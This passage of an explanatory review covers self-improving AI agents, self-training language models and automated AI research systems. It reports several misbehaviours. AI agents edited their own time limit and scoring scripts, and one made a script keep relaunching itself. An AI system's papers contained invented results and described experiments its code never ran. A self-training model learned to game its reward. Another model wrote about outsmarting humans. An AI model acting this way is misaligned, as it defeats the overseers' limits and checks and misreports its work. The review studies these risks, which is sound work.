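*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025), by Maxime Robeyns and colleagues at the University of Bristol, describes a simpler loop than the Darwin Gödel Machine, which appeared a month later. The agent with the best results so far makes the next edit. According to a summary in *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), one part of the agent looks through the archive of earlier results and proposes a change, and another writes the code. The aim is to make the agent cheaper and faster as well as better at solving problems. Its score rose from 17% to 53% on a random subset of SWE-bench Verified.

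That is a slightly larger gain than the Darwin Gödel Machine's, but the two groups used different tasks, so the figures do not show which method is better. The third row of the table above gives a fairer comparison. For that row, Zhang and colleagues imitated the Bristol approach of always building on the best agent. Their imitation, which was not the original program, scored about ten points lower than the full method.

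Both systems favour parents that score well, on the assumption that an agent that programs well will also produce good descendants. Wang and colleagues, at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) in Saudi Arabia, question this assumption in their work on the Huxley-Gödel Machine. An agent might, for instance, gain a few points by adding special cases that make its code harder to edit.

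The Huxley-Gödel Machine evaluates an agent by its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants. Suppose agent A solves 45% of its tasks but its descendants average 30%, while agent B solves 35% and its descendants average 42%. A rule based on the agents' own scores would select A, but the Huxley-Gödel Machine would tend to select B because edits that start from B have produced better agents.

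This is a better measure of what seed AI needs, the ability to produce good improvers. Wang and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, a system that knew the true value of this measure could simulate a Gödel machine. A real system has to estimate that value from the agents it has tested, and if an agent has no children, the estimate relies only on that agent's own results.

*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports that the Huxley-Gödel Machine scored 56.7% on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. This is higher than the Darwin Gödel Machine's 50%, but the base model was different and the set of tasks was smaller, so the new way of choosing parents may not explain the improvement.

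*Hyperagents* (2026), by Jenny Zhang, Clune and others at Meta and elsewhere, addresses another limitation of the Darwin Gödel Machine, which relies on a handcrafted step to generate instructions for each edit. This works reasonably well for programming, since an agent that gets better at programming also gets better at editing its own code. It works less well for other skills, such as reviewing research papers, because improving at them does not necessarily make an agent better at editing its code.

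A hyperagent is a single program that contains both an agent that does the task and a "meta agent" that can edit the whole program, including the instructions and methods it uses to make edits. The system still keeps an archive like the Darwin Gödel Machine's. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), this approach has improved results in more than one domain.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the more open-ended a self-improvement process becomes, the harder it is to keep it improving and stop it from degenerating. EURISKO's attempts to rewrite its own control loop only ever produced bugs. An archive makes such failures less serious because the system can go back to an earlier agent, but every failed attempt still uses compute.

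### AIDE² and the ignition test

Weco AI, a company that makes an AI research agent called AIDE, applied the idea to agents that do machine learning research. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, describe the system, AIDE², which has two loops. In the inner loop, an agent tries to improve code for a task, such as training a more accurate model, until it has spent a fixed budget. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the inner agent's scaffold. The grade for each new inner agent *a* is its average score over *T* tasks:

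*g*(*a*) = (1/*T*) × Σ *r*(*a*, *t*)

Here *r*(*a*, *t*) is the score of agent *a*'s solution to task *t* on private data. The inner agent receives only a public score while it works, so it can't directly optimise the private score that decides whether it is kept. About a quarter of the rewrites that AIDE² graded and rejected had beaten the current best agent on the public score.

In the main run, the outer loop proposed 99 rewrites over eight days and accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 scored by Weco's own commercial agent, which people had spent two years developing. Two other complete runs accepted two and four rewrites.

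The starting agent always worked on its highest-scoring solution and put its full history into most prompts. The final agent switches between five strategies, such as making cautious changes or rewriting aggressively. Every five steps, it also tries a new strategy on its best solution. The final agent replaces the history with a short summary, which made its prompts about 50 times shorter on two benchmarks and left more of the budget for new attempts.

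Srikanth and colleagues then tested the agents on four benchmarks that had played no part in the run. Higher scores are better.

| Benchmark | Start | After 47 rewrites | After 85 rewrites | Weco's own agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 1536 | 1713 | 1790 | 1511 |
| MLE-Bench (machine learning contests) | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| FML-Bench (research code) | 15.0% | 19.7% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
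| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasts) | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

The gains clearly carried over to new tasks, even to weather forecasting, which was unlike anything in the run. The comparison with Weco's own agent is less impressive than it looks. The final agent had a large lead on ALE-Bench, but Weco's agent, after two years of human work, was no better there than the simplified starting agent. On FML-Bench, the final agent and Weco's agent were practically tied.

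The gains may fade with more rewrites. In the table, only the ALE-Bench score clearly improved between the 47th and 85th rewrites, while the other three barely changed.

AIDE² also reduced cheating without being instructed to. Srikanth and colleagues asked the agents to speed up small programs for graphics processors, then checked whether the programs were still faster inside a real training run. The share of programs that crashed or lost most of their speed advantage fell from 55% to 32%, compared with 39% for Weco's agent. Separately, the final agent included a patch for a scoring script that failed every test case if any one crashed. The patch was helpful, but it also means that an agent could change how the system scored it.

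Srikanth and colleagues call AIDE² recursive self-improvement because each accepted rewrite becomes the agent that the next round edits. This is a generous use of the term, since the improved agents did none of the rewriting during the main run. Weco's own agent proposed every rewrite using Claude Opus 4.7, while the inner agents ran on the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash. One version of the Darwin Gödel Machine has a similar setup, in which the original agent makes every edit.

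In the "ignition test", the improved agent from the 47th rewrite took over the outer loop and ran it three times, for 50 steps each. Weco's agent did the same from the same starting point. The final grades averaged 0.780 for the improved agent and 0.782 for Weco's agent. The improved agent got close to its final grade after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for Weco's agent, but three runs each were too few to rule out chance.

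An agent that was better at research was therefore not measurably better at improving research agents. More runs might reveal a difference, but Srikanth and colleagues considered them too expensive.

### Does the fixed base model cap the gains?

The main objection to all this work is that a scaffold can only bring out abilities the base model already has. If so, an agent that edits its scaffold will eventually find a good one and stop improving until somebody trains a better model. Zhang and colleagues accept that the Darwin Gödel Machine is limited in this way and leave it to future work to let the system retrain its model.

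Some evidence suggests that the limit is not very tight. Srikanth and colleagues tested agents with different base models on ALE-Bench, with a budget of $20 per run. Gemini 3 Flash with the final AIDE² scaffold scored 1858, while Anthropic's much stronger Claude Fable 5 scored 1796 with the starting scaffold, so improving the scaffold raised the score on this benchmark more than switching to the stronger model did.

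But part of that gain came from fixing a basic fault. At this budget, 48 of the starting agent's runs ended early because its prompts had grown too long for the model. On MLE-Bench, the final scaffold gave Claude Fable 5 no clear gain.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's results are similarly mixed. Zhang and colleagues took the best agents from their two runs and replaced the base models:

| Agent developed on | New base model | First agent | Best agent |
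|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

Each score is for the benchmark on which the agent developed. The first row shows that both the scaffold and the model matter. The same scaffold had reached 50% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the newer model added almost ten points with no further self-improvement. The Polyglot agent used o3-mini for its test tasks during development, and its scaffold hardly helped the Claude models. The scaffold may have made up for weaknesses in o3-mini that the Claude models did not have.

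Scaffolds may also add less to stronger models. Live-SWE-agent, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) includes in the same line of work, writes new tools for itself while working on a problem. It raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 70.6% to 75.4%, according to *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026). That is a gain of about five points, compared with 30 for the Darwin Gödel Machine, though the methods differ and a high starting score leaves less room for improvement. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that newer models need less-elaborate scaffolds on current coding benchmarks, but expect some parts, such as external memory and parallel work, to remain necessary for harder tasks.

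So the objection seems broadly right, although a good scaffold can sometimes make up for a weaker model. A better test would be to run the same loop on several base models until each stopped improving, then compare the levels they reached. None of these groups has done this. The published runs stopped after at most 150 iterations, too early to show the limit.

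## Models that produce their own training

Several groups have tried to overcome the limits of a fixed base model by letting a model produce the training material used to adjust its own numerical settings, or weights. People normally supply this material, as examples to imitate, problems with known answers, or judgements about which answer is better.

In three well-known designs, the model grades its own answers, sets its own problems or writes its own training data. All three raised test scores at first. In longer runs of similar methods, performance has mostly levelled off and then got worse.

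### Grading its own answers

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, had a model act as its own grader. The group, from Meta and New York University, started with Llama 2 70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters. They first trained it on 3,200 human-written answers to instructions and 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer. A round of self-training then had four steps:

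1. A separate, fixed model writes new instructions.
2. The model in training writes four answers to each one.
3. It grades each answer out of five, three times over, and takes the average.
4. The best and worst answers form a pair, and DPO trains the model to favour the better one.

Yuan and colleagues trained their model in three iterations, the first on human examples and the next two on its own output. Its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 9.94% after the first iteration, 15.38% after the second and 20.44% after the third.

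The model also became a better grader. It agreed with human rankings of two answers 78.7% of the time before self-training and 81.7% after. This is some evidence that a model can get better at improving itself, but the gain is small compared with the earlier rise from 65.1% to 78.7%, which came from training on human-based grading examples.

Some of the higher win rate may come from longer answers, since the average length more than doubled and automatic judges tend to rate longer answers higher. But the researchers' blind comparison on 50 instructions showed the same trend. Gains were smaller in mathematics and reasoning, which Yuan and colleagues took as a sign that the model mainly learned to use knowledge it already had. They stopped while scores were still rising, but expected the effect to level off.

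### Setting its own problems

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from Tsinghua University and two partner institutions in which one model both proposes problems and solves them. A program that runs code grades the model's work, instead of the model grading itself.

Each problem consists of a program, an input and an output. Suppose the program adds the first and last numbers in a list, so that the input [3, 5, 9] gives 12. The solver may have to predict the 12, find an input that produces 12, or write the program from several examples and a short description. Training works as follows:

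1. The proposer looks at some earlier problems and writes a new one.
2. Python runs the program twice. The system rejects it if it crashes, uses a forbidden module or gives two different outputs. Otherwise the output goes into the answer key.
3. The solver attempts the problem, and Python checks the answer.
4. Reinforcement learning updates the model in both roles.

The solver earns a reward for correct answers. The proposer's reward depends on *s*, the share of eight attempts in which the solver succeeds:

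*r* = 1 − *s* if 0 < *s* < 1, and *r* = 0 otherwise

A problem earns no reward if the solver always or never gets it right. It earns 0.5 if the solver gets it right four times out of eight, and 0.875 if the solver gets it right once. The formula therefore gives the highest rewards to problems the solver can barely solve, which causes trouble in long runs.

The main experiment started with Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, an open model with 7 billion parameters. After 500 training steps, its average score on coding and mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparable model trained on human-selected problems scored 48.6. Most of the gain was in mathematics, although the model had practised only on code.

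Larger models gained more, with the 3-billion-parameter version improving by 5.7 points and the 14-billion-parameter version by 13.2. On problems like those in training, the smallest model levelled off at around 200 steps, while the two larger models kept improving. Like the STOP results, this counts against the claim that a modest starting system is enough for self-improvement.

Zhao and colleagues also tried training only the solver, using the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B. This raised the model's average score from 39.8 to 45.4, compared with 46.8 for the full method, which also trains the model to set better problems. Learning to set better problems therefore added only 1.4 of the 7 points gained.

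"Zero" means that humans wrote none of the training problems. The base model had already learned from a huge amount of human text and code, and people had designed the problem types and the checks. Zhao and colleagues found that human oversight was still necessary, partly because a version built on Llama 3.1 wrote about outsmarting "less intelligent humans" while solving a problem.

### Writing its own fine-tuning data

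Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, describe SEAL, an MIT system in which a model writes "self-edits", its own data and instructions for fine-tuning (a short additional training run). In the main experiment, the model had to absorb facts from a passage:

1. The model reads the passage and writes a list of its implications.
2. Fine-tuning on this list produces an altered copy of the model.
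3. The copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The model writes five such lists for each of 50 passages. SEAL selects the list that produced the best copy for each passage, and trains the original model to write more lists like those.

Zweiger and colleagues ran two rounds with Qwen2.5-7B, then tested it on new passages. The table gives the share of questions answered correctly after fine-tuning on one passage at a time or on 200 together.

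| Training material | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the model's lists before SEAL | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and GPT-4.1's lists | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and the model's lists after SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

The difference between the third and last rows measures how much better the model became at producing its own training, which is close to what the first of the four claims requires. But further rounds brought diminishing returns, probably because the model had already settled on a style of list that was easy to learn from. Simply asking for longer lists also helped.

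In a second experiment, the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B chose settings for its own fine-tuning on visual puzzles, such as how fast to learn and whether to add rotated copies of the examples. One round of training raised the success rate of its self-edits from 20% to 72.5%. But the test used only eight puzzles, which Zweiger and colleagues picked because the model could solve them with the right settings, and it solved all eight with settings chosen by people.

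*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that SEAL's self-edits can change only the training data and settings, while a fixed procedure applies the update. SEAL also needs questions and answers for every passage, and it is slow. One round required 750 short training runs, which took about six hours on two high-end graphics processors.

### Collapse in longer runs

Two rounds are too few to show whether gains fade. In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran six self-training methods, including Absolute Zero, for 15 rounds on a model with 4 billion parameters. Accuracy rose, levelled off and then fell with every method.

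They examined one loop, R-Zero, more closely. It works somewhat like Absolute Zero but treats the solver's most common answer as correct. The results below are for 500 mathematics problems, with eight attempts at each.

| Round | Correct on a single attempt | Solved at least once in eight | Different correct solutions per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.6% | 73.8% | 2.70 |
| 4 | 43.0% | 75.4% | 2.64 |
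| 8 | 38.3% | 68.6% | 2.09 |
| 15 | 28.9% | 55.6% | 1.41 |

Wang and colleagues' explanation is that the model soon runs out of new things to learn from its own output. Further training makes it repeat its favourite solutions and lose the others. To detect this, they train a small language model on each round's data and measure how much harder the next round's data is to predict:

*C*ₜ = *ℓ*(*D*ₜ) − *ℓ*(*D*ₜ₋₁)

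Here *D*ₜ is the data from round *t*, and *ℓ* is the small model's average prediction error after training on round *t* − 1. A value near zero means the round contains almost nothing new. In all six methods, this signal dropped below a set threshold one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. Stopping once it had stayed below the threshold for two rounds gave an average accuracy of 46.3%, compared with 39.0% for continuing.

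Adding outside problems similar to the ones the model had failed brought a further gain of about two points. Neither remedy supports the seed AI hypothesis, since one ends the loop and the other relies on outside problems. But the models were small, and a larger one might take longer to run out of things to teach itself.

Collapse can also start with the questions. *R-Diverse* (2026) found that new questions often look different from earlier ones but exercise the same skills. Its fixes outperformed R-Zero in Wang and colleagues' comparison, but its accuracy still fell in the long run.

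In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues at Stanford (2026) criticise rewards like Absolute Zero's, which favour problems that are hard but solvable, because the easiest way to earn them is to make problems needlessly complicated. When they trained a model to invent theorems, over 80% of its theorems eventually had conclusions made of several alternatives joined by "or".

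Their solution was a "Guide", a fixed copy of the starting model that scores each new problem for clarity and relevance to a target problem the solver has not yet solved. The proposer's reward is the difficulty reward multiplied by this score. With the Guide, a 7-billion-parameter model was still solving new problems after 200 rounds. By then it had solved more of the 3,323 target problems than a 671-billion-parameter model could in four attempts at each. The comparison favours the smaller model because it had practised on those same problems throughout.

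This is the best evidence that self-training can continue well beyond a dozen rounds. But the curve Bailey and colleagues fitted to their results still has a ceiling, about 7% higher than the one for ordinary reinforcement learning. The system also needed the target problems, the Lean proof checker and a grading guide that the researchers had refined by looking for flaws in its output.

Some collapses may come from a more ordinary training fault. Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, trained models on a fixed set of programming problems with an automatic grader, so the models could not corrupt their own problems. Scores still rose and then fell, sometimes almost to zero, and standard penalties for moving too far from the earlier model did not prevent the fall. Better training methods might fix that kind of collapse without new outside data.

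### When the grader drifts

A model that grades itself may gradually come to reward its own habits. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026) notes that AI judges can favour models similar to themselves, and that most self-rewarding methods try to improve the answers but not the judge. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) mentions one response, which is to have the model also judge its own judgements. This could catch careless grading, but the second judgement may share the biases of the first.

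In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in loops like Absolute Zero's. They rewarded the solver either for matching a program's true output or for agreeing with its own other answers to the same task. They also switched off the filter that rejects programs that crash or have inconsistent outputs.

With the filter on, accuracy rose from about 14% to 71% with the true reward and 67% with the agreement reward. Without the filter, accuracy fell below 1% with either reward. With the agreement reward, the solver learned to give the same wrong answer every time, which earned it nearly the maximum reward. Training with the true reward failed because the proposer filled the training data with programs whose output varied from run to run, so there was no reliable answer to learn from.

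When the filter let through 5% of the programs it should have rejected, the gap between agreement and correctness during training rose from 0.16 to 0.44. Test accuracy held up until the filter let through a much larger share, so someone watching only the test scores would have noticed the problem late.

When a model trains on its own text, the filter that chooses the text has to select for something relevant. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, trained two models on their own text for ten generations. The text kept its systematic structure when the filter was tied to a task, but not when it removed text at random. So a model can do much of its own grading if a reliable external tool, such as Python or Lean, determines what it learns from.

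### Learning without forgetting

New training can also overwrite old skills. When Zweiger and colleagues applied one SEAL self-edit after another, accuracy on earlier passages gradually declined.

*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same MIT laboratory, uses one model as both teacher and student. Only the teacher sees an expert's worked example. The student writes an answer, and training moves its word choices towards those the teacher would have made. Because the student learns from its own answers, its weights need to change less than if it learned by copying the expert's example.

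With self-distillation, Qwen2.5-7B learned to answer science questions, use tools and reason about medicine, one after another, without losing the earlier skills. With ordinary fine-tuning, each skill declined once training on the next began. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026) gives a theoretical reason: self-distillation can preserve the model's old ways of solving problems, while ordinary fine-tuning overwrites those that conflict with the new material.

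The method still depends on expert examples, and some forgetting remains. It also needs a capable model to begin with. On science questions it did worse than ordinary fine-tuning at 3 billion parameters, but four points better at 7 billion and seven points better at 14 billion.

### Ineffable Intelligence

David Silver wants to train AI without any human data. He led reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind and worked on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, which mastered board games. Fortune (2026) reported that he had left to start Ineffable Intelligence, a London company formed in November 2025, and that by September it had added six "cofounders", four of them his former DeepMind colleagues.

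The company is building what Silver calls a "superlearner". Two partners at Sequoia Capital, which invested in it, say its mission is to make "first contact with superintelligence" and describe its method as "No pre-training. No imitation" (Huang and Lin, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*). Index Ventures' *The Superlearner* describes a system that would discover all knowledge, including language and science, from its own experience. Lightspeed's *Ineffable Intelligence* adds that the system would learn by interacting with engineering environments. These accounts come from investors and describe a goal rather than experimental results.

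If the superlearner worked, it would be a much better test of seed AI than Absolute Zero, because it would not start with what people have already written. The main precedent is AlphaZero, which learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself, without studying human games. But the rules of each game determined exactly which moves were legal and who had won. A system meant to discover science needs environments that give equally reliable feedback across a far wider range of problems. Huang and Lin describe the superlearner as learning "in a world built to teach it", and people would presumably have to build at least the first version of that world.

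## Systems and start-ups that automate AI research projects

People choose the tasks for AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine and define how the results are scored. A research project also involves finding a question worth asking, designing experiments to answer it, and interpreting the results. Since 2024 several groups have built systems that attempt all of this, mostly for machine learning, where the experiments run entirely on a computer.

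The best-known systems have opposite weaknesses. Sakana AI's AI Scientist chooses its own research questions but cannot reliably evaluate its answers. Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch and the system built by the start-up Recursive make measurable improvements, but only on problems for which people have already defined a single numerical score.

### How the AI Scientist produces a paper

Sakana AI introduced the AI Scientist in 2024, with collaborators at the University of Oxford and the University of British Columbia. It is a scaffold that uses existing language models to write machine learning papers. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, describe the system in *Nature*. The first version starts from a template, a short working program that people supply. One template trains a small transformer on the works of Shakespeare. The system then goes through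 four phases:

1. Ideas. A language model proposes variations on the template and on its own earlier ideas, each with a hypothesis and a plan. It searches a database of scientific papers for up to ten rounds and discards ideas that look too similar to existing work.
2. Experiments. The system plans up to five experiments, and a coding assistant edits the template to run each one. If the code crashes, the assistant reads the error message and gets up to four more attempts. Each experiment can last two hours. The system records the results in a journal.
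3. Writing. It fills in a blank conference paper section by section from the journal, and searches for papers to cite.
4. Review. Another set of prompts, the Automated Reviewer, scores the paper using the guidelines of a leading conference.

Sakana AI put the AI Scientist's cost at about $15 per paper. It also reported that when one set of experiments hit the time limit, the AI Scientist edited its code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. In another run, the system changed a script so that the script kept launching itself.

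### What outside critics found

Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, tested the system's first version on their own subject. They asked it for ways to reduce the energy use of recommender systems, which suggest films or products. They had to write the training program, the code for the graphs and two example ideas, although they had expected to need only a prompt.

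Five of the twelve proposed experiments failed because of coding errors. One experiment that ran was meant to save energy, but its paper reported better accuracy from a method that used more computing resources. The novelty check relied on simple keyword searches and wrongly classified several well-known ideas as new, including micro-batching, a way to process training examples in small groups.

The papers cited a median of five sources, and only five of the 34 citations were from 2020 or later. Several papers contained invented numbers, and the finished text still contained the placeholder "Conclusions Here". Beel and colleagues compared the quality to the work of an unmotivated undergraduate rushing to meet a deadline. They still thought the system was a significant advance, because a complete paper cost only $6 to $15 and took 3.5 hours of human work. They used a version of GPT-4o from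 May 2024, so some of the coding errors may be due more to that model than to the method.

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, raised the more serious charge of plagiarism. They asked 13 experts to look for existing work that resembled AI-generated research, whereas earlier studies had asked experts how novel such research seemed. The experts concluded that 24% of 50 AI-generated documents had copied earlier work or borrowed heavily from it.

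According to the Intelligent Systems Group (2025), Beel's research group, The AI Scientist's developers replied that human authors also commonly leave out related work. That is true, and a missing citation doesn't prove copying. But a system that overlooks earlier work will spend compute on rediscovering it.

### Tree search and the workshop paper

*The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) introduced a version of the AI Scientist that needs no template. People give it a broad topic, and it writes its own code and explores a tree of experiments, in which each node is a program and its results. The system runs several nodes at once and marks a node as faulty if the program crashes or if a model that can read images rates its graphs as unclear. It then repairs some faulty nodes and develops the more promising of the others.

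The system first gets a basic prototype working, then tunes its settings, runs the main experiments, and finally removes parts of the method to see which ones matter. After each of these four stages, a language model picks the best node in the search as the starting point for the next. The search is much like AlphaEvolve's, except that it often relies on a language model's assessment instead of a measured score.

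In 2025 the team tested this version by submitting three papers to a workshop on deep learning ideas that had not worked as hoped, held at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. The organisers had given permission, and the reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers came from an AI but not which ones. One of the three, which reported a negative result, received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average threshold for acceptance, while the other two fell short. The organisers said they would very probably have accepted the higher-scoring paper, but the team withdrew it, as it had planned to regardless of the outcome.

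A fully AI-written paper had passed blind review by people, but the workshop was not very selective, accepting 70% of submissions. Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready* quotes Jodi Schneider, an information scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, who thought a mediocre graduate student could have done as well. Clune, one of the system's developers, called the papers "okay but not great". The team judged that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference, which accepted 32% of submissions.

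The Decoder reports that the system also wrongly credited the LSTM, a well-known type of neural network, to a 2016 work by Goodfellow. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber had published it in 1997.

People selected the papers but did not edit them. The team kept the most promising outputs at each stage and chose the final three partly on whether the code ran and correctly implemented the idea. Lu and colleagues argue that the system would have produced the same papers without this filtering, but among many others and at a greater total cost. Someone would still have had to find them, so people supplied some of the research taste in this experiment.

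The new version was more expensive but still cheap. Clune told Scientific American that a paper cost around $140 and took up to 15 hours, whereas Schneider said a graduate student might need a whole semester to write a first workshop paper.

### An automatic reviewer with different faults

If a system could judge its own papers, it would not need people to filter them. Lu and colleagues tested the Automated Reviewer on papers that ICLR had already accepted or rejected. They measured its balanced accuracy:

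balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of accepted papers it accepts + share of rejected papers it rejects)

For comparison, they used an experiment in which another conference, NeurIPS, sent about 10% of its submissions to two separate committees. The human figures below measure how well one committee's decisions matched the other's.

| Reviewer | Accepted papers it accepts | Rejected papers it rejects | Balanced accuracy |
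|---|---|---|---|
| Human committee | 48% | 83% | 66% |
| Automated Reviewer, papers from 2017–2024 | 83% | 55% | 69% |
| Automated Reviewer, papers from 2025 | 83% | 48% | 66% |

The last row is the fairest test, because the model could not have seen those decisions in training. Sakana AI concludes that the reviewer matches human performance, and by this measure it does, but it makes the opposite mistakes. The human committee rejected about half of the papers that the other committee had accepted. The Automated Reviewer rejected few good papers but accepted about half of those that the conference had rejected. The comparison is inexact because the two conferences had different submissions.

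Leniency is probably the worse fault in a closed loop, because a system that built on every paper this reviewer approved would soon be relying on a lot of weak work.

The reviewer also sees only the finished paper, so it can't check whether the experiments took place as described. *One Reflection Is Not Enough* (2026) compares the second version of the AI Scientist with a newer system, SAGE, on twelve topics. One of the AI Scientist's papers described a simulation of particle collisions with two standard physics programs, but the code only fitted a simple formula to labels it had generated itself. Another described a quantum computing experiment with simulated noise, but the code simulated none. SAGE had similar problems and scored only slightly higher overall, at 52.0 against 48.2.

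The Automated Reviewer's scores suggest that the AI Scientist's papers improve with newer base models and with more experiments per paper. Both trends are plausible, but the first is not evidence of self-improvement, because the newer models came from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, not from the AI Scientist's discoveries.

The published AI Scientist system accumulates ideas and notes, but it does not use its findings to redesign itself. Clune hopes this will change. In UBC's *Researchers create an “AI Scientist” that conducts its own scientific research* (2026), he imagines communities of AI agents in which each discovery builds on the system's own earlier ones.

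### Karpathy's autoresearch

Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released autoresearch in March 2026. Its agent tries overnight to train a better small language model. The system leaves out most of what the AI Scientist does, including writing a paper.

The project has three main files. One prepares the data, and the agent must not change it. Another contains the model and the training procedure, any part of which the agent may rewrite. The third contains a person's instructions to the agent in plain English. techntrek (2026) adds that the agent can't install new software packages or change the code that calculates the score.

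Karpathy (2026) describes a loop in which an agent edits the training code, trains the model for five minutes on a single graphics processor, checks whether the score has improved, and keeps or discards the change. Not counting the time between runs, the agent can run 12 experiments an hour, or nearly 100 in a night.

The score is the number of bits per byte on text that the model has not trained on. A language model reads text in chunks called tokens and assigns a probability *p* to each one. If the text has *B* bytes, the score is

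bits per byte = (1/*B*) × Σ −log₂ *p*(token)

A lower number of bits per byte is better because it means the model predicted the text better. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens keeps the comparison fair when the agent changes how the model splits up text. For example, one model might divide 1,000 bytes into 250 tokens and use 4 bits for each, while another divides them into 200 tokens and uses 4.8 bits for each. The second looks worse per token, but it uses 0.96 bits per byte, compared with 1.0 for the first.

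Karpathy left the agent running for about two days on a small version of nanochat, a language model project that he had already tuned by hand. It found around 20 changes that helped. All of them also worked on a model twice as deep, and together they cut the time to train a model as good as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

The five-minute limit makes the search fast but restricts what it can find. A change that slows a model's learning at first but improves it after a week of training would fail the test. Karpathy's check on a deeper model reduces this worry, although even that model is tiny by commercial standards.

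The agent in Karpathy's project never edits itself, and the model it trains is far too weak to replace the one that powers the agent. Karpathy introduces the project with a joke about a future in which the code has become a "self-modifying binary that has grown beyond human comprehension". In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic give agents a similar but harder job, an open problem in AI safety.

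### Recursive and its founders

Recursive Superintelligence wants to turn this kind of loop into a general research system. The company announced its plans in May 2026, having raised more than $650 million at a valuation of $4.65 billion. GV (formerly Google Ventures) and Greycroft led the investment, and the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD also took part. Recursive had fewer than 30 employees at the time, according to The Star's *Notable researchers join US$4bil effort to build self-improving AI* (2026). It is unrelated to the chip design company Ricursive Intelligence.

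Richard Socher, formerly chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, is the chief executive of Recursive Superintelligence. The other seven founders are Clune, Josh Tobin and Tim Shi (both formerly at OpenAI), Yuandong Tian (Meta), Caiming Xiong (Salesforce), and Tim Rocktäschel and Alexey Dosovitskiy (both formerly at Google DeepMind). According to GV's *Recursive Superintelligence*, four employees worked on the Darwin Gödel Machine with Clune, so the company now has much of that project's experience.

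Recursive first aims to build a system with the capability of "50,000 PhDs", which would work on AI before moving to other sciences. Socher calls the eventual result a "Eureka machine" that would make nearly all of humanity's future inventions. In July 2026 Recursive agreed to a $410 million deal with Amazon's cloud business for computing infrastructure. In Amazon's announcement, Socher justified the plan by arguing that AI is code and that AI can write code.

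That leaves out data and chips, and Socher has said that the technology will take years to build.

### Recursive's first results

Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (June 2026) reports an automated research system's results on three benchmarks. The system proposes an idea, implements it, runs an experiment and uses the result to choose the next one. It pursues many lines of research at once and combines the promising ones. Before it accepts an improvement, it checks whether the gain came from chance or from exploiting a flaw in the scoring.

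| Benchmark | Measure | Previous best | Recursive |
|---|---|---|---|
| NanoChat Autoresearch | Bits per byte after five minutes of training (lower is better) | 0.9372 | 0.9109 |
| NanoGPT Speedrun | Time to train a small model to a fixed standard | 79.7 s | 77.5 s |
| SOL-ExecBench | Average score for 235 kernels (higher is better) | 0.699 | 0.754 |

The first benchmark is Karpathy's own task. The previous best solution came from autoresearch@home, a public collaboration between several dozen people and hundreds of their agents. Recursive's system started from Karpathy's original code, and its solution reached the quality of Karpathy's first overnight run about 1.3 times as fast as the community's did. The comparison looks fairly careful, because Recursive ran the community's solution ten times with different random seeds, after removing some minor tricks that exploited the scoring. However,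 Recursive ran the comparison itself and decided which tricks to remove.

The system made one of its biggest gains by storing information about pairs and triplets of neighbouring words in lookup tables, which gave the model a better memory for short phrases. The model learned how much to use this information. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic警告的递归AI，田渊栋新公司刚刚走出了「第一步」* (2026), the idea is related to earlier work by the Chinese company DeepSeek, but this variant had not appeared in public research.

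Recursive also tried the task from a much weaker starting point, a plain transformer that scored 1.059. The system improved it to 0.9344, slightly better than the community's best. Recursive acknowledges that the underlying language models may have already learned many of the techniques in training, so the system did not necessarily discover them independently. The result is also not evidence that a seed AI could start small, because the system that improved the simple starting code was itself complex.

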